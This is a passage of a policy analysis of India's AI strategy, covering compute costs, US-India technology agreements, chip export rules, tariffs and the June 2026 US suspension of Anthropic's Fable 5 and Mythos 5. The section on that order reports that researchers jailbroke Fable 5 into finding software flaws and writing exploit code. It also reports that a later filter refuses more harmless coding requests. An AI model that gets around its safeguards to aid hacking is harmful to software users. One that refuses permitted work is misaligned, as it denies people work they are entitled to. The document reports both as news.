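Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, also wants the money to go elsewhere, but for a different reason. He argues that governments should subsidise things that wouldn't happen without them, and that the compute needed for a given level of ability gets cheaper every year whatever India does. No foreign company is going to record India's hundreds of languages and dialects on India's behalf, so he would spend less on chips and more on data. This argument works well for useful everyday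 models, but it doesn't help much with the frontier, because the cost of training the newest best model keeps rising even as the price of last year's falls.

India could also run other countries' open-weight models on its own machines. *The AI Race* (Sharma, 2026), an article in an Indian defence magazine, proposes setting aside a basic amount of compute that no foreigner can revoke and using it to run such models. Sharma admits that the ones worth running are Chinese, "which Delhi will hate", but notes that nobody in Washington can switch them off.

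In November 2026 Sarvam announced a service for running open-weight models, several of them Chinese, and Indians argued about whether a company with subsidised chips should be doing that. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, consider the question legitimate but blame the government for backing a few chosen companies without building an industry around them. The decision also suggests something about demand, since Sarvam has gone furthest in training Indian models and evidently expects customers to want foreign ones as well.

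### Bargaining, partners and robots

Several writers think India should stop arguing about models and acquire something the countries with frontier AI need. In the collection by Singh and colleagues, Konark Bhandari contrasts "strategic leverage" with "sovereignty moonshots". He proposes that India find a bottleneck in the supply of AI hardware and build its industrial and foreign policy around it. His main candidate is the packaging and testing of central processing units, the general-purpose chips that work alongside GPUs. Data centres are using more of these chips, and packaging and testing them is easier than making advanced GPUs. India also exports $50 billion of Apple products and might use that position to enter Apple's wider chip supply. Bhandari wants India to act soon because its negotiating terms may worsen as frontier AI grows.

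But chip packaging is also a poor bottleneck because the work is easier. Malaysia and Taiwan already package chips on a large scale, so India would gain leverage only if buyers couldn't turn to them.

Yadav would use India's market as leverage, since no large AI company can ignore it. This probably helps in dealing with companies. But India was Anthropic's second-largest market in June 2026, according to Stan, and Indian users still lost access, because the American government made the decision.

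Under Joshi's June 2026 proposal, the "managed interdependence" of the planned G42 supercomputer, India would keep depending on foreigners but try to make that dependence safer through Indian rules. Shrivastava (2026) argued similarly in March, in *Rethinking Sovereign AI as Strategy*, that a government should decide which parts of an AI system it must own, which it can govern without owning and which it can safely rent. For instance, it might insist on its own computers for sensitive work but adapt a foreign model for a farm advice service. In *Resilience, Not Replication*, subrishastry adds that India should spread its dependence over the United States, Japan, South Korea and Europe instead of copying China's drive for self-reliance, which is still incomplete after three decades.

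This is close to what India does, and it is probably the most realistic of the proposals. Its weakness is that a government has to decide in advance which kinds of dependence are manageable, and it may find out only in a crisis that it was wrong. Yadav recalls that Indians had treated foreign models like electricity, something to plug into without worrying about who made it. Until June 2026, a sensible official might well have classed them as something to rent.

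Sharma's own bet is on robots. Indian companies would first assemble them from non-Chinese parts, then replace those parts with Indian ones, starting with the higher-level electronics and then motors, as drone makers have done since India restricted Chinese imports. He argues that robotics hasn't yet had its equivalent of ChatGPT, and that when it does, the winners will be those with large fleets gathering real-world data. India could put more robots to work than anyone except China, then trade robots and manufacturing capacity for advanced chips and guaranteed access to the best models.

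Sharma calls this enormously difficult, and it may be even harder than he suggests. Low wages give Indian businesses less reason than most to buy robots, and Chinese companies already dominate robot manufacturing. Still, he asks what others would need from India, a question that most of the debate about models leaves out.

### Two years behind

Sharma opposes a frontier effort because he thinks India would never catch up. He writes that starting two years behind and chasing a frontier that moves exponentially is "a recipe to spend billions to stay 2 years behind".

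Some arithmetic shows what he means. Suppose the compute in the largest training runs grows by a factor of g each year and India is L years behind. To stay L years behind, India must also multiply its largest run by g every year. To catch up in T years, it must multiply it each year by

h = g^(1 + L/T).

Outside estimates of the training compute of the largest models rose from about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 to 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, so g is about 5 per year. If India started two years behind, it would have to increase its training compute fivefold every year to stay two years behind, and elevenfold every year to catch up in four years. Sarvam 105B is about four years behind the largest models of 2025 by compute alone, so Sharma's starting point of two years is generous.

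The gap in spending supports the same conclusion. Bhandari puts American spending on AI data centres in 2025 at $400 billion, 80 times the annual fund that seemed ambitious in June.

Compute isn't all that matters, however, because followers can learn from the leaders' published methods and mistakes. The Economic Survey 2025-26 cites 2024 research that found open models were closing the gap with closed ones. DeepSeek alarmed the American industry with a model whose base was trained with perhaps a seventh of the compute that outsiders estimate for GPT-4. So a two-year lag isn't inevitable. But DeepSeek's engineers already had experience of large training runs, which India is only beginning to acquire, and catching up with the leaders for a while is easier than passing them. Sharma is very likely right that ₹50,000 crore a year would not buy India the lead.

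Advocates of a domestic model reply that even an inferior one can be worth having as insurance. The Takshashila Institution's *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India* argues that India needs basic ability in computing, data, models and applications to protect itself in case foreigners ever cut it off completely. Sarvam's chief executive, Pratyush Kumar, told Indians not to confuse access with ownership, in Business Today's *'Don't confuse access with ownership'* (2026). In *Why India Needs AI Sovereignty*, Srinivasan (2026) defines sovereignty as being able to keep working when something outside one's control changes, and calls for at least two credible Indian models by 2030, along with tested fallbacks for critical services.

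How much this insurance is worth depends on what else India would have after a cut-off. Let V be the yearly value of access to the best foreign models and p the chance of losing it in a given year. Say that an Indian model would preserve a share q of that value, and that the best open-weight model already on Indian machines would preserve a share s. The Indian model then adds

p × (q − s) × V

a year if q is larger than s, and nothing if it isn't. In the spring of 2026 the best Chinese open-weight models were far ahead of Sarvam 105B on general tests, so for most work s was larger. A hospital that lost its American model would do better with a downloaded Chinese one. The Indian model would earn its keep in Indian languages, where it may simply be better, and in places like the armed forces, where officials may refuse to trust Chinese software at all.

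The formula leaves out skilled people, who are more valuable insurance than the model itself. A downloaded model gets out of date, and its developers may never release another. Somebody in India would then have to update it or train a replacement. Sharma agrees that India should keep the skills to adapt open-weight models. His main disagreement with his critics is about training models from scratch.

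Some evidence on that narrower question counts against him. The finance ministry's economists describe the skills involved as "underground knowledge", which people rarely write down and only learn by building models. Sarvam's index score more than doubled once it trained its own model instead of adapting a French one, though the new model's larger and newer design must explain some of the rise. Chariot's developers redesigned how their models, which IANS also describes as pre-trained from scratch, break up Indian scripts. That is hard to do with a finished model, which has already learned to read text broken up in another way.

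This insurance is incomplete, because the chips are American too. Business Today's *India’s AI dream runs on a stack it does not control* (2026) makes this point about software as well as hardware. If Washington stopped selling chips, those already in Indian hands would still work, but Sahdev estimates that a chip is out of date within a few years and close to scrap after about eight. India could use its existing chips to get through a short dispute or to gain time to find other suppliers, but it couldn't keep up with other AI developers. Chips that American cloud companies own in India might not be available even as a stopgap.

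The insurance is cheap by comparison. A training run with as much compute as GPT-4 would take about 14 million H100-hours, which would cost roughly ₹200 crore at the mission's price, or 2 per cent of its budget. Salaries, experiments and failed runs would add to that, perhaps several times over. A cluster the size of Sarvam's could do the run in about 140 days. A run on the scale of the largest models of 2025 would cost 25 times as much as the GPT-4-scale run. Sharma therefore seems right about the race, and his critics about training, as long as the government treats the training as insurance rather than as an attempt to compete in the race.

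### Choice, means or timing

India could train a model up to about the scale of GPT-4 but has chosen not to. The mission has handed out well over half the GPU-hours that such a training run would need, and it has spare chips, but officials preferred to support many smaller projects. India can't yet train a model at the scale of the 2025 frontier or beyond, mainly because it lacks a large enough cluster and people who have run one.

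Both kinds of abstention look temporary. The finance ministry's reasons for staying away from the frontier are shortages of capital, chips, power and water, so most of the official case against a frontier model would disappear if those shortages eased. The ministry's economists say that present constraints need not decide the future. Neither they nor Sharma argue that India ought not to have such a model, or that the world would be safer if it didn't. The government is planning its own GPU and, according to Rakshit Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*, has begun work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control.

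A promise not to train a frontier model would therefore rule out few models that India would otherwise train in the next year or two, though it would also bind later cabinets. Its effect would also depend on where the compute limit was set. If all the parameters of BharatGen's planned trillion-parameter model were active and the team used 10 trillion tokens, training would take 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would allow that plan, while a limit of 10²⁵ would force the team to redesign the model so that only a fraction of its parameters were active for each token.

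## What does the United States offer India, and what does it ask in return?

Since 2023 American governments have offered India chips, investment, joint research and a place in their main supply-chain group for AI. They have asked India to guard sensitive technology, depend less on China, regulate AI lightly and buy more American goods. During the tariff dispute, the Trump administration also pressed India to stop buying Russian oil. The United States has not asked India in any published text to hold back from training AI models, and in several texts the two governments promise to help developers move faster.

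### From iCET to TRUST

Joe Biden and Narendra Modi announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in May 2022, and their national security advisers launched it in January 2023. Through it, senior officials met regularly to discuss AI, chips, quantum computing, space, telecoms and weapons, with companies and universities involved. At the launch, the Biden administration said it would work with Congress to ease exports of high-performance computing technology to India.

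The results were mostly in hardware. General Electric and the state-owned Hindustan Aeronautics signed a memorandum on making fighter-jet engines in India. Micron, an American memory-chip company, began building a packaging plant in Gujarat, with Indian governments paying most of the cost. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department took three Indian nuclear organisations off its list of foreign bodies that need special licences for American goods. This lifted an old restriction on technology, and India didn't have to limit its weapons programme in return. India's side of iCET consisted of more talks on export controls and regulatory barriers, and nothing in it was legally binding.

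Donald Trump and Modi renamed the effort TRUST ("Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology") on 13 February 2025. In their joint statement, they promised to produce a plan by the end of that year for financing, powering and connecting large AI data centres in India built with American technology. They also promised to cooperate on access to processors and on developing AI models. India in turn would encourage the use of "verified" vendors, which in practice means avoiding Chinese ones, and would help protect sensitive technology.

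TRUST was a better offer than iCET for a country short of chips, but it too was only a joint statement that set no quantities and no penalty for missing the deadline. By August the two governments were in a tariff dispute. American officials still cite TRUST as a basis for working together, though most new commitments since then have come through Pax Silica.

### What became of the Quad's technology work

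The leaders of the four Quad countries set up a technology working group in 2021. Its members have studied weak points in chip supply, backed a trial of open telecoms equipment in the Pacific state of Palau and funded joint research on AI for farming. In July 2025 their foreign ministers added an initiative on critical minerals. None of this work binds the members. India gets research partners and some influence over technical standards, and has few obligations beyond taking part.

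India was due to host the Quad's leaders in 2025, but the summit didn't take place that year. By November 2026, all four members were signing their main technology commitments through Pax Silica. The Quad still has uses, but Pax Silica seems to have overtaken it on AI supply chains. One reason is that Pax Silica includes South Korea, which makes much of the world's advanced memory, and the Netherlands, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. The change has a disadvantage for India, because the Quad's four members take turns hosting, whereas the US State Department launched Pax Silica and calls its meetings.

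### Pax Silica and the February partnership

Seven countries signed the Pax Silica Declaration in Washington on 12 December 2025. India joined as the tenth member on 20 February 2026, at the AI summit in New Delhi. An Associated Press report carried by Newsday (2026) called this a reset after friction over energy and tariffs.

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has published the full text of *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025). The main benefit is that the signatories say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, from minerals and electricity through chips to models and applications. This is much weaker than a guarantee of access. The signatories don't specify how many chips they would provide, what would happen in a crisis, or who decides whether a partner is still trusted.

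The requests are just as soft. Members agree that economic security requires "reducing excessive dependencies", and they "understand the importance" of helping each other enforce their own rules on sensitive technology. They intend to cooperate on screening foreign investment and, where appropriate, to act together against dumping and other unfair trade practices. MDDI (2025), Singapore's digital ministry, described the declaration as non-binding when Singapore signed, so neither India nor the United States would break a legal duty by ignoring any of these clauses.

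The signatories also encourage partnerships in "frontier foundation models", among other fields. That could mean Indian engineers helping to train a model or an Indian bank renting one from a company in California. The wording favours neither reading and doesn't reserve frontier training for the Americans.

India and the United States also signed a bilateral addendum that day, a joint statement on an "AI Opportunity Partnership". The two governments rejected what they called the "paralysis of fear" about AI, according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. They promised to align their regulation and strengthen supplies of chips and energy. In Lokmat Times, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs Pax Silica, said the regulatory promise meant rules that let builders and start-ups "test, deploy, and scale rapidly". India's foreign ministry stressed critical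 minerals and "trusted compute", according to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026).

Washington's interest in India is partly commercial. In July 2025 Trump ordered federal agencies to promote exports of the "American AI stack", which includes foundation models, chips and servers, according to a brief by C. Raja Mohan for ISAS (2026), a research institute in Singapore. He argues that India's engineers, data and market make it indispensable to the United States. That is a bit strong for a country that Washington left out of the founding group, but India plainly matters as a customer. In *India and the United States*, Raja Mohan (2026) also expects closer ties in chips and computing to affect Asian geopolitics.

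American companies want different things from India. Nvidia earns more if Indians train their own large models, because they would need its chips. Companies that sell access to models would rather Indians rent them. The export programme serves both. If India finds American models cheap and good enough, it may never build a competitor, which would benefit the companies selling models without anyone having to ask India to promise not to compete.

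### A "comprehensive partner"

India was among 35 countries that signed a Joint Statement on AI Opportunity at the second Pax Silica summit, held in Washington on 25 June 2026 (Deccan Chronicle, *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains*, 2026). In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories back regulation that encourages innovation and investment. India and the United States had taken much the same position in February, so for India the statement mainly added other countries to an existing agreement. Delegates also discussed wider access to compute, chips and private investment (South Asian Herald, 2026).

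The phrase "comprehensive partner" also dates from this summit. IANS's *India a key tech partner, says US official after Pax Silica launch* (2026) quotes Helberg telling a reporter that "India has the potential to be a comprehensive partner." He went on to talk about making chips and processing minerals, and when the reporter asked about China, he said that supply chains depended too heavily on several places. No text defines the term or attaches anything to it. As an inducement, it suggested status but did not come with a seat or a vote.

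Partner countries are still subject to American security rules. When The National (2026) asked about that month's restrictions on Anthropic's models, a State Department representative said that American dominance in technology and protecting it were compatible, and that Pax Silica was based on that understanding.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 India signed a more specific document, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, with the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. By then 24 governments belonged to Pax Silica, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins US-Led Declaration to Secure AI Supply Chains Amid China Competition*, so the ten signatories were a smaller and more committed group.

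The signatories want to protect sensitive technology and infrastructure. They define sensitive technology broadly enough to cover software, materials, manufacturing ability and knowledge. A technology is sensitive if its theft or illicit acquisition by a hostile actor could cause harm, such as by giving that actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Infrastructure includes ports, power networks and data systems, which the signatories want to protect from disruption, hostile control and data leaks. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives these definitions in detail and reports that the signatories call for stronger enforcement of national rules against "undue access, influence or control". They also aim to draw up a joint list of technologies and supply chains that need more protection, according to Free Press Journal's *India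 Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative*.

This requires more of India than the February text did, because a shared list would give American officials something to check. For instance, if the IndiaAI Mission's suppliers rent spare GPU time to foreign customers, Washington will probably want India to identify those customers, since a Chinese company that can't easily buy the best American chips might rent them in Mumbai under another name.

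India and the United States may also disagree about who is hostile, particularly over Russia. American officials might object to an Indian laboratory sharing AI techniques with a Russian one, while Indian officials might see nothing wrong with it. The word "undue" is vague enough to allow that dispute, and India could lose it because most of the other signatories are American allies or close security partners.

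India gets a say in how the group develops. The signatories propose five working groups, on regulation, AI adoption, supply chains, secure industrial and shipping hubs, and security. According to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026), the working groups' tasks include protecting critical technology from unauthorised access and misuse. The signatories also stress mutually beneficial access to new technology, but again they set aside no chips or models for India.

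There isn't much public money either. The State Department said in March that it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, but Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) found nothing in the records it examined showing how much, if any, Congress had appropriated. Divided equally among 24 members, the fund would give each about $10 million, while Indian companies alone are planning data centres that cost billions. The department hopes to attract private investors and sovereign wealth funds, which could make the total much larger. For now, the declaration's working groups are India's most concrete gain from it.

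### Beijing's reaction

The day after the signing, a Bloomberg reporter asked Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about the agreement. She replied that AI was a shared asset of humanity and that countries should not draw ideological lines or form "exclusive groupings" (China's Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on November 16, 2026*, 2026). She didn't mention India or threaten anyone. When the reporter asked whether China would bring up the agreement when Xi Jinping met Trump, she said only that the two sides were in communication. Beijing had a reason to keep its answer mild because that meeting was so close.

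State media were harsher. Science and Technology Daily's *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026) accuses Washington of turning supply chains into weapons of rivalry and argues that cutting China out would raise costs and slow development for everyone. The newspaper quotes Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which said in January that Pax Silica still lacked "an implementation mechanism". The working groups are meant to provide one, though in November they were only proposals.

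The argument about cost is fair for India, which buys many Chinese electronic components and would pay more for most substitutes. But the newspaper leaves out China's own export controls on rare earths, which are partly why other countries want new suppliers. It also cites the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, which reported that many middle powers are joining everything instead of choosing sides. India fits that description, since it signed the declaration without leaving BRICS or the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation.

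### What the chip rules allow

Chip rules matter more than these declarations to anyone training models. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the diffusion rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy practically none. India and most other countries were in the middle tier and could generally import chips only up to a national cap for 2025 to 2027.

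The Commerce Department counted the cap in a unit called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation.

An Nvidia H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The cap of 790 million therefore came to about 50,000 H100s. Small orders didn't count towards it, and American cloud companies or Indian firms that met strict security conditions could apply for larger allowances.

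The IndiaAI Mission's whole pool, equal to perhaps 24,400 H100s, would have fitted under the cap twice. Yotta's planned 95,000 GPUs would not have fitted without special permission. If India had bought its full allowance and put every chip in one cluster, a run of 100 days would have produced

50,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

where the second number is an H100's realistic speed in operations a second and the third is the number of seconds in 100 days. That is about a third of the compute that outsiders estimate for the largest models of 2025. So the rule could have kept an Indian developer behind the frontier, but India was behind it for other reasons anyway.

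On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the diffusion rule and would not enforce it. Some articles in 2026 still describe India's cap as if it applied. Exports to India now fall under rules from 2022 and 2023, which require licences for advanced AI chips going to China and a list of other countries that doesn't include India. Since 2018, India has also belonged to the licensing group that gives America's closest partners easier access to many sensitive goods. An Indian cloud company can therefore normally import an H100 without a licence of its own.

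India can buy American chips fairly freely, but some buyers would need a licence, including Indian subsidiaries of Chinese companies and anyone on the American list of restricted organisations. American law also restricts sales for nuclear weapons and missiles, and Indian buyers can't legally pass the chips on to China or Russia without permission. When the Commerce Department announced the end of the diffusion rule, it also warned companies everywhere that using certain Huawei AI chips could break American export law.

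The Commerce Department could bring back a cap without India's consent, just as it imposed and dropped the last one. It also does not hold itself to the discipline it wants from partners. CEPA, a Washington think tank, quotes the technology policy scholar Pablo Chavez on the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China for a 25 per cent fee: "Discipline for the coalition, carve-outs for Washington." An Indian official could reasonably ask why India should police its data centres to keep such chips from China when the American government takes a share of Nvidia's sales there.

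### Tariffs, oil and the February deal

Half of the 50 per cent tariff that the United States placed on Indian goods in August 2025 was a general duty, which Trump justified by citing the trade deficit and Indian trade barriers. The other half was a penalty for buying Russian oil. In early February 2026, the two governments agreed on an interim trade framework that would cut the rate to 18 per cent.

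In their joint statement, the United States and India said they would significantly increase trade in technology products, "including Graphics Processing Units" and other goods for data centres. India said it intended to buy $500 billion of American products over five years, including aircraft, energy and technology. That is $100 billion a year, more than twice what the United States sold India in goods in 2024. The two governments also agreed to cooperate on export controls and investment screening.

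The clause on chips is welcome for India, but it sets no quantity or delivery date and doesn't rule out future restrictions. It reads more like a sales target than a guarantee of access. It may not change much, since India wants the chips and Nvidia wants to sell them.

The joint statement doesn't mention Russian oil. But when Trump lifted the oil penalty by executive order, he declared that India had committed to stop importing Russian oil, directly or indirectly. He also directed the Commerce Department to monitor whether India resumed imports, so that the penalty could be reinstated. India never publicly confirmed such a commitment, and a week later its foreign minister insisted on strategic autonomy in Munich. Each government could therefore describe the deal differently to its own voters.

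On the day India joined Pax Silica, the US Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs. The Oman Observer noted that this threatened to upset the February deal, since the ruling removed the legal basis for the 18 per cent rate. Trump then imposed a temporary 10 per cent duty on most imports under a different law, which limits such duties to 150 days unless Congress extends them. That period ended in July. It is unclear how much of the February deal survives in December 2026, and the rate on Indian exports may no longer be 18 per cent.

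### Has Washington asked for restraint in AI?

In the published texts, India has agreed to protect technology from outsiders and to reduce its dependence on some of them, but not to restrict what it builds for itself. Complying with the San Francisco Declaration would not prevent it from training the largest model in the world.

The diffusion rule came closest to setting a limit, but it did so by denying technology. Washington didn't ask India to agree to the cap on chips and offered nothing for accepting it. The rule also reflected concern about dangerous models, and required licences to export the unpublished parameters of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. But it governed only where American technology could go, so an Indian company that managed to train a model of that size on its permitted chips would not have broken any commitment.

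Since then American policy has moved further from such a request. In February and June 2026 India signed statements in favour of faster AI development at Washington's request. These wouldn't legally prevent a later American government from seeking a limit, but its negotiators would have to explain why India should hold back after the United States had told it to "scale rapidly". Indian negotiators could also cite Pax Silica, which lists frontier models as a field for partnership.

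If Washington ever asked India to limit AI training, the oil dispute would probably be a better guide to its methods than anything it has proposed on AI. In that dispute, it wanted India to stop a particular practice, offered lower tariffs in return, had officials watch for backsliding and kept a penalty in reserve. None of the other dealings combined all four. India could buy less oil without publicly promising anything, but limiting training that way would be harder. Anyone who tracks ships can see tanker traffic, while a training run takes place inside a data centre, so American negotiators would probably need a written commitment and some right to inspect.

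## How far can India rely on American supply?

The members of Pax Silica say they will try to give trusted partners access to AI technology, but they don't say what happens if a member later decides to withhold it. In June 2026 the US government cut off access to two of the most capable models for all foreigners, including Indians, without warning. It reversed the decision within three weeks. Indians have argued about the cutoff ever since, often citing older cases in which a foreign supplier held back reactor fuel, computers or rocket engines.

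### The order of 12 June

Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards against misuse, especially hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme in which selected organisations use Anthropic's models to find weaknesses in important software before attackers do.

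The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5.21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, nearly 3 am on Saturday in India. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

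The letter cited national security without giving details, and the reasons came out piecemeal. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said the administration was pressing Anthropic to fix the jailbreak and hoped to lift the controls quickly, according to India Gazette's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, another official blames Anthropic's response to the problem and says the dealings between the company and the administration damaged trust.

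Anthropic complied but objected. It said that the jailbreak was narrow, that the flaws were minor, and that recalling models over such findings would stop every frontier developer from releasing new ones. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted Congress to set out a transparent process for doing so. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws in the company's tests. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a product to defend. If the results are right, a hacker cut off by the order could have got the same help from a Chinese model, at least on the task that caused the alarm.

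On 26 June the US government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Four days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export Mythos 5 or Fable 5, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). In exchange, according to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks, help develop standards for future models, and report malicious activity to the government. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time but refuses more coding requests that are harmless. It promised American officials earlier access to important new models and a large amount of compute for testing them. Fable 5 came back on 1 July.

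All these conditions concerned only Anthropic and the US government. Washington asked nothing of India, and India probably could not have offered anything that would have ended the suspension sooner.

### What Indian users lost

Indian companies lost fairly little in June. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so few could have built anything important on it. Those that had could switch to an older Claude model or a competitor's model.

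Indian firms that build products on American models would have more to lose in a later cut-off. Tata Consultancy Services, India's largest IT company, has agreed to give Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries and to build products with it for banks, hospitals and public bodies. A bank can't quickly replace the model inside a regulated product. *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs* (Gupta, 2026) reports that experts expect Indian firms that have moved to other models to stay with them for some time, because going back would require new performance tests, retraining and regulatory certification. The same requirements would make a sudden cut-off painful for any firm that had stayed with American models. Gupta found companies looking at open-weight Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen, which they can run more cheaply on machines in India.

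Hosting Claude in India would not have protected Indian users from the June order. Indian officials had been pressing for local hosting before the cut-off, arguing that banks, telecoms companies and critical infrastructure could not depend on systems hosted abroad, according to Outlook Business' *India Wants Anthropic's AI Models To Be Hosted Locally Amid Cybersecurity Fears*. Local hosting would help keep data in India. But the order applied to foreigners wherever they were, including Indian engineers working in California, so Anthropic would have had to switch off a copy in Mumbai too. Only a copy that Indians could run without Anthropic's help would have kept working, and Anthropic doesn't sell its models that way.

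Mythos was the bigger loss. A handful of public and private Indian organisations had recently gained access to it through Glasswing, according to Metro Vaartha's *Govt agencies, private companies among Indian entities given access to Anthropic's Mythos*. This showed some trust in a country that, as Outlook Business' *What is Anthropic's Mythos AI and What Does India's Access Mean?* points out, belongs to neither NATO nor Five Eyes, the intelligence-sharing group of five English-speaking countries.

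Gupta reported in early July that Washington had kept its restrictions on Mythos 5 and that only Glasswing's original members could use it. This conflicts with Lutnick's letter, which lifted the restrictions on both models. Most likely, the legal restriction had ended but Anthropic was still clearing foreign partners with American officials, as its announcement suggests. India was still negotiating access on 13 July, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, later got access for controlled tests, using limited data on an isolated system (Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*). India therefore waited longer for Mythos than the suspension's formal dates suggest, and it had no published rule to appeal to during those weeks.

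### What Washington told India

India has sought assured access to American AI technology. S. Krishnan of the electronics ministry raised the issue in Washington around the time of the second Pax Silica summit on 25 June. Speaking of technology that India was supposed to build into public services, he said, "We can't have abrupt cutoffs" (ANI, *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability*, 2026).

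Krishnan told ANI that the Americans had explained how they would make sure access was "not an issue" for trusted partners. In Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off*, he went further, saying the Americans had said that access to technology, once provided, would not be cut off. "I think that was ensured," he added. He also said they were considering a system for reviewing some models before release. These remarks suggest that India might have to wait for a new model but could count on keeping access to it.

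Jacob Helberg, the American official Krishnan had met, was more guarded in public. In The Tribune's *US says in talks with India on Anthropic Fable model rollout*, Helberg calls the talks sensitive and promises a "gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models safely, for India as well as the United States. He doesn't say that access will continue. Neither government has published a text of the assurance, so it rests on Krishnan's recollection of a conversation. The assurance that Indians wouldn't be locked out also came while they were still locked out of both models.

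Some Indians want firmer terms. Gupta quotes the lawyer Nikhil Narendran, who thinks India should ask to be treated as an ally, or at least for a transparent framework for trusted partners based on Pax Silica. Jaspreet Bindra, who runs an AI consultancy, warns that without fixed tiers Washington could use access as a bargaining tool. Clear rules would have shortened the wait for Mythos, but they would not have prevented the loss of Fable 5 on 12 June, because the order made no exception for allies. British and Japanese users lost access when Indians did, and Washington first relaxed the order only for American organisations.

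Krishnan seems not to have relied on the assurance. In the same conversation with reporters, he said India needed at least three or four trusted sources for a variety of technologies.

### The response at home

Within three days of the order, the government had asked NITI Aayog to find the gaps in India's AI strategy, according to Kumar. NITI Aayog's advice could lead to a wider IndiaAI Mission or a new programme. Officials also wanted more data centres in India so that processing stays in the country. Karandikar, a member of NITI Aayog, called the controls a wake-up call for self-reliance (PSU Watch's *US AI export controls wake up call for India to be self-reliant*). He thought the mission had achieved a lot in a year but might have to do more because the technology was moving so fast.

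The most practical step was in cybersecurity. CERT-In set up what officials called a war room, where it tests critical software with models India can already get. Reports differ on how Krishnan compared these models with Mythos. Gupta quotes him as saying they are 60 to 70 per cent as capable, while Prokerala's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reports him as saying India can do 60 to 70 per cent of the testing with them. The second version is easier to understand but less comforting, because the remaining flaws are presumably the hard ones that a hostile user of a better model would find first.

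In November, officials were considering a ban on foreign frontier models in critical departments, in areas such as defence and aerospace, according to Business Standard. The ban was likely but not yet policy, and the officials who described it were anonymous. Parts of the defence sector are already developing language models that run without connecting to outside networks. Officials were also talking to the mission's developers about widening what their models can do, and expected several more companies to release models over the following 12 to 15 months.

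For a weapons system the policy makes sense whatever one thinks of American reliability, since no army should depend on a server that a foreign official can shut down. It would be harder to justify in cybersecurity. CERT-In spent months trying to get a foreign model because the Indian ones weren't good enough, and under a strict ban India would have to defend its networks with weaker tools than its attackers use.

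### Tarapur, Cray and the rocket engines

Indians who distrust foreign supply usually cite Tarapur first, a nuclear power station north of Mumbai that General Electric built in the 1960s. Under a 1963 agreement, the United States promised to sell India all the enriched uranium the station needed for 30 years, and India promised to buy it nowhere else. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, shipments slowed. In 1978 Congress passed a law barring such exports to countries that did not open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection, and India refused. President Jimmy Carter approved two more shipments in 1980, and the Senate let them go ahead by 48 votes to 46.

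Two years later, the United States and India agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. China and Russia later supplied it too. The written 30-year American promise had lasted only about half its term because the US Congress changed the law. The contract still helped India, since the Americans accepted a replacement supplier when they could have tried to block one. A spoken assurance about AI would give India a much weaker claim.

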